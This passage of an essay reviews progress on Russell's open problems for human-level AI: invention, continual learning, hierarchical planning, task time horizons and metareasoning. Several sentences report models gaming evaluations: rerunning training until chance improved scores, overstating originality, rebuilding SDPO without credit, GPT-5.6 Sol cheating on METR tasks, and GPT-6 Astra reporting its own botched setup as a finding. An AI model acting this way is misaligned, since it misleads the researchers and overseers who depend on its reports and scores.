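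Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. It also slowed training a lot, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups made the methods sound more original than they were.

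Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result in a 2026 experiment. It also cut the models off from the internet, partly because agents in its earlier experiments may have focused too much on existing work. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled published ones.

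The comparison with SDPO is a harder test than it looks, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, while many other researchers were presumably trying ideas that didn't. A typical researcher with the same computing budget might have failed too. One method is also a very small sample. But the results count against the idea that a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can invent equally well in any field.

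### Keeping what has been learned

To learn cumulatively, a machine also has to keep its new concepts and use them later. A language model can store something new in three places.

The first is its weights, the adjustable settings that training changes. Knowledge stored there lasts and affects everything the model does. But developers normally stop changing the weights when they release a model, and add knowledge by training a new version. For example, researchers published the SDPO method, and within months it was in the weights of newer models.

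The second is the context, the text the model is currently processing. A model can learn a new definition from the context and use it immediately, but the definition is lost when the conversation ends. The third is external notes, which the model writes to a file and reads later. Notes can accumulate indefinitely, but they don't change the model itself, so each time it has to find the right note and work out again how to use it.

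Notes may be more powerful than they sound, since science also accumulates through writing. But scientists spend years studying what others wrote until they can use it without looking it up. Researchers in continual learning (lasting learning that continues after training) want models to do the same.

The main obstacle to cumulative learning is that new training tends to damage old knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). When they taught a model new facts by ordinary training, its score on a separate set of general knowledge questions fell by 89 percent. When they used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts, it learned just as much, and its score fell by only 11 percent.

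In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote out its implications and then trained on what it had written. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward useful material. The model then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But its performance on earlier passages declined as it learned new ones. Both experiments mostly involved learning separate facts, which is far from learning a concept and then building a theory on it.

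Models don't yet make up for this with context and notes. Epoch AI tests learning from experience with Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it well from training. A model that could get better at such a game by playing it might also be able to learn a new job by doing it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve by playing.

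Hassabis told Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". DeepMind's AlphaZero programs had kept learning from their own games, but he did not know whether those techniques would work in the much messier real world. He considered putting a user's data into the context only a first step, and wanted a method that changes the model itself over time.

Hassabis thought that human-level AI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning as the likely areas. He didn't rule out that scaling existing ideas would be enough, but he leaned towards thinking it wouldn't be. His view is surprisingly close to Russell's list, given that he runs one of the companies that have gained most from scaling. He is much more optimistic than Russell about timing. In January he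 expected human-level AI in five to ten years, and by May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he thought it could come in four years or sooner.

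## Discovering high-level actions and managing mental activity

Russell estimates that a PhD takes about a trillion primitive actions (p. 87). A primitive action is the smallest step an agent can take, such as a signal that moves one finger to type one letter. Nobody could plan a PhD at that level, so people plan it as a dozen or so high-level actions, such as finding a supervisor or running an experiment, and work out the details of each one as it gets closer.

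Russell's third problem is how a machine could discover high-level actions for itself, and his fourth is how it could decide what to think about. He writes that a system that could do both would be "a formidable decision maker in the real world" (p. 92).

### How high-level actions make planning easier

Suppose a task takes 16 steps, with four choices at each step. There are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences. If the planner instead has four high-level actions, each lasting four steps, a plan is a sequence of four of them, and there are only 4^4 = 256 such plans. After picking a plan, the planner works out its four parts separately, with 256 ways to do each. It has to consider 256 + 4 × 256 = 1,280 candidates in total.

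Planning with high-level actions only works if the planner can judge a high-level plan before filling in the details, and if the details of one part don't affect the others. Real tasks meet these conditions only roughly, but this approach saves so much computation that the planner has time to go back and fix some conflicts.

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalized high-level actions in reinforcement learning as "options". An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing a primitive action at each step, and a condition for stopping. For example, an option for leaving a room can start anywhere in the room, moves the agent towards the door, and stops in the doorway. An agent can learn how much reward an option usually brings and where it ends, then plan with it as if it were a single action.

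By 2019, programs could already make complex plans if engineers gave them the hierarchy of actions. According to Russell, the programs still lacked a way to build the hierarchy themselves (p. 89).

### The standing-up test

Russell imagines a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors, and asks whether it could discover standing up. Engineers can easily train a robot to stand by rewarding it for raising its head, but then they have already decided that standing is worth learning. Russell wants the robot to find out for itself that standing is useful because it makes walking, shaking hands and seeing over walls possible. He also wants machines to discover useful actions that have no name in any language because people haven't thought of them. He calls this ability the most important step towards human-level AI (p. 90).

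Researchers had made some progress in simulation before the book came out. In 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues gave simulated robots no task and rewarded them for behaving in ways that a second network could tell apart. Some of the robots learned to run, jump and do flips, and the researchers used these skills as building blocks for harder tasks. But a robot can fall over in many distinguishable ways, so a method that rewards variety will produce many useless actions along with useful ones.

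Learning options from a task's own reward has been difficult too. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) write in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that such methods tend to fail in practice and often produce degenerate options. They instead began by training a network to predict the next primitive action of expert agents that were visiting coloured places in a certain order. The data did not include which place an expert was heading for, but the researchers could work it out from the network's internal activity.

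They then added a second network that steered the first by changing this activity. It learned to hold each change for many steps before switching to another, and each change made the agent head for a particular place. Each change was therefore very close to an option, with a stopping condition that the network had learned. The method worked both in a simple grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot that had to control each joint.

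Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to choose among these high-level actions. The new tasks had longer routes that passed through places in new orders, and they offered little reward along the way. The method learned tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed, because it could explore by trying different destinations instead of leg movements.

This is real progress on the problem Russell described, and it came from combining fairly familiar ideas, as he thought it might. But the experts were already moving purposefully from place to place, and the second network was given whole recorded routes during training, whereas Russell's robot would have nobody to learn from.

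### Borrowing the human library

Language models avoid most of this difficulty by learning from text. Russell describes a "library" of actions that people pass down through language and culture (p. 87). In 1910, getting a seat on a plane took research, letters and negotiations with aviation pioneers. Buying a ticket is now a single step in a plan, and a language model's training text contains many descriptions of how to do it. The model can therefore plan a trip without discovering any of the actions involved.

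An agent can also add to the library by writing programs. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft. When Voyager succeeded at something new, it saved the program that had worked and could call it from later programs. These programs form a hierarchy of actions, though GPT-4 had already learned from text about Minecraft which things were worth making.

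Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that nobody knew how to get a machine to learn the levels of a plan on its own. He accepted that a language model could produce the upper levels of a plan to travel from New York to Paris, because people have written about such trips. But he said it could not plan down to the muscle movements needed to get out of a chair. A stronger view is that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning.

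Robots provide some evidence about the lower levels. In 2023 Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of a robot arm, so that it produced movement commands in the same way as words. RT-2 could follow some instructions about objects that had not appeared in the recordings. Such a model can therefore connect instructions in words to movement, at least for short tasks. But people chose the tasks and demonstrated the movements, so RT-2 doesn't show that a robot could pass the standing-up test.

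### How long a task can agents complete?

If language models had made no progress on planning, they should fail at long tasks. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent is usually much faster than the expert. Most of the tasks are in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

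The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few sufficiently hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

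Later results depended even more on how METR scored them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

The trend in AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Recent gains may also represent more progress than earlier ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than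 going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Agents do worse on the messier tasks that come up at work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But two months later, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed without help only 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

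Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have badly overestimated agents by relying on METR's tasks. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, the task lengths estimated from METR's work are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures for the same models. The gap is too large to ignore, although the exact ratio is doubtful because he had to infer the METR figures from scores on other benchmarks. The 80 percent threshold is also very sensitive to bad tasks, because no agent can reach it if a quarter of the tasks people assign are impossible.

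These results rule out the claim that there has been no progress, since even a four-hour programming task requires an agent to direct many smaller steps toward one goal. But task length is an imperfect measure of hierarchical planning. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem, and an agent can get far by remembering what it has tried and responding sensibly to the next error. It also learned about testing, debugging and the other high-level actions of programming from human writing, so the results are much weaker evidence against LeCun's narrower objection that machines don't discover the levels for themselves.

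### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

Russell illustrates the fourth problem with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. For each move, AlphaGo performed millions or billions of computations of the same kind, each of which added a branch to a tree of possible continuations and evaluated the position at its end (p. 91). A single rule could manage these computations. AlphaGo followed the moves with the highest sum of two numbers, an estimate of the move's quality and a bonus that shrank as the program explored the move more.

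Russell thought Lee Sedol probably did at most a few thousand computations per move, but of many kinds. Lee could divide the board into smaller contests, decide to keep a group of stones alive, think about how, and dismiss any move that ignored a serious threat. In 2019 nobody knew how to organise such varied thinking in a machine or how to divide time between the parts. Russell was sure that AlphaGo's simple design could not work in the real world, where decisions can affect billions of primitive steps.

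### What a computation is worth

Choosing what to compute next, and when to stop and act, is called metareasoning. Russell worked on it with Eric Wefald around 1990. They defined the value of a computation as:

expected value of the choice made after thinking − value of the present best choice − cost of thinking

Suppose a program has to choose between move A, worth 0.60, and move B, which it estimates at 0.55. A check would show that B is really worth either 0.75 or 0.35, with equal chance, but doing the check lowers the result by 0.02. If B is worth 0.75, the program will choose B, and otherwise it will choose A. Before subtracting the 0.02, the expected value with the check is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675, which is 0.075 more than choosing A without it. Subtracting the 0.02 leaves a gain of 0.055, so the check is worth doing.

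Thinking is useful only if it might change what the program does. If the check could only show that B was worth 0.58 or 0.52, the program would choose A either way and would have wasted 0.02.

A program can't apply the formula exactly to everything it might think about, because working out the value of each computation would take more time than it saved. Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as considering only one computation at a time. That approximation can make a program stop too soon when two computations are useful only together.

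### Learning to think from reward

Reasoning models learn to manage their thinking without using this formula. Training reinforces the steps in successful attempts at a problem, so if those attempts more often include rechecking a doubtful line, the model will recheck doubtful lines more often.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rewards for correct answers and for using the right format, but without examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its written working grew much longer, and it began to reconsider its steps and try other approaches.

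Reasoning models are a surprisingly good answer to Russell's problem of managing mental activity. A reasoning model can test a special case, set itself a smaller goal or write a program, so its thinking is more like Lee Sedol's than AlphaGo's. Developers didn't have to write separate rules for managing each kind of thought.

But rewarding correct answers can also teach a model to waste effort. The training algorithm can't easily separate the useful steps in a successful attempt from the useless ones, so it may reinforce both. And if developers don't penalise long answers, the penalty for thinking time in Russell and Wefald's formula is effectively zero, so training doesn't favour shorter thinking.

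Early reasoning models wasted a lot of computation. Xingyu Chen and colleagues found in late 2024 that such models could use about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary language models to add two and three. The first solution in a model's working was correct in over 92 percent of the cases they studied.

In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could control. On easy puzzles, the models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but beyond a certain difficulty they wrote less and failed, even though they had room to continue. Critics pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and others required very long lists of moves. Stopping early on those puzzles could be a sensible use of effort.

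Developers have since found practical ways to move some of these decisions outside the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it added a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. Many systems also let the user set how much effort a model should spend.

### Choosing experiments

An AI researcher faces the same problem as Russell and Wefald's program, because each experiment uses computing time and may or may not change what the researcher does next. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make these choices on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison.

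Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. At that rate, it could match 40 hours of an expert's computing in about 17. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be small. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, but some tasks had only two, so the best human attempt is an easier standard to beat than it sounds.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Sherburn found no such acceleration when measuring the quality of the final results instead.

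Epoch AI found much worse judgement when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Checking a few failed runs would have taken almost no effort and changed the conclusion, so it was well worth doing by Russell and Wefald's formula.

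Astra's mistake is the opposite of wasting effort on easy arithmetic. One likely reason is that a computer can check mathematical answers during training, which teaches a model when checking helps. Rewarding a model for noticing that an experiment was badly designed is much harder. Hong and colleagues similarly found that models did better on Epoch AI's clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of overall capability, met the organisation's standard for its employees.

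TasteVal also leaves out a large part of metareasoning, because it gives the model a problem to work on. Russell notes that an agent in the real world could do almost anything next and can't consider every option (p. 92). Models are weaker at choosing from this wider range. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

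This kind of judgement is hard to measure because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and treated experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. Although the company looked for cases where people agreed, it estimated that human researchers would match those answers only 77 percent of the time.

METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.
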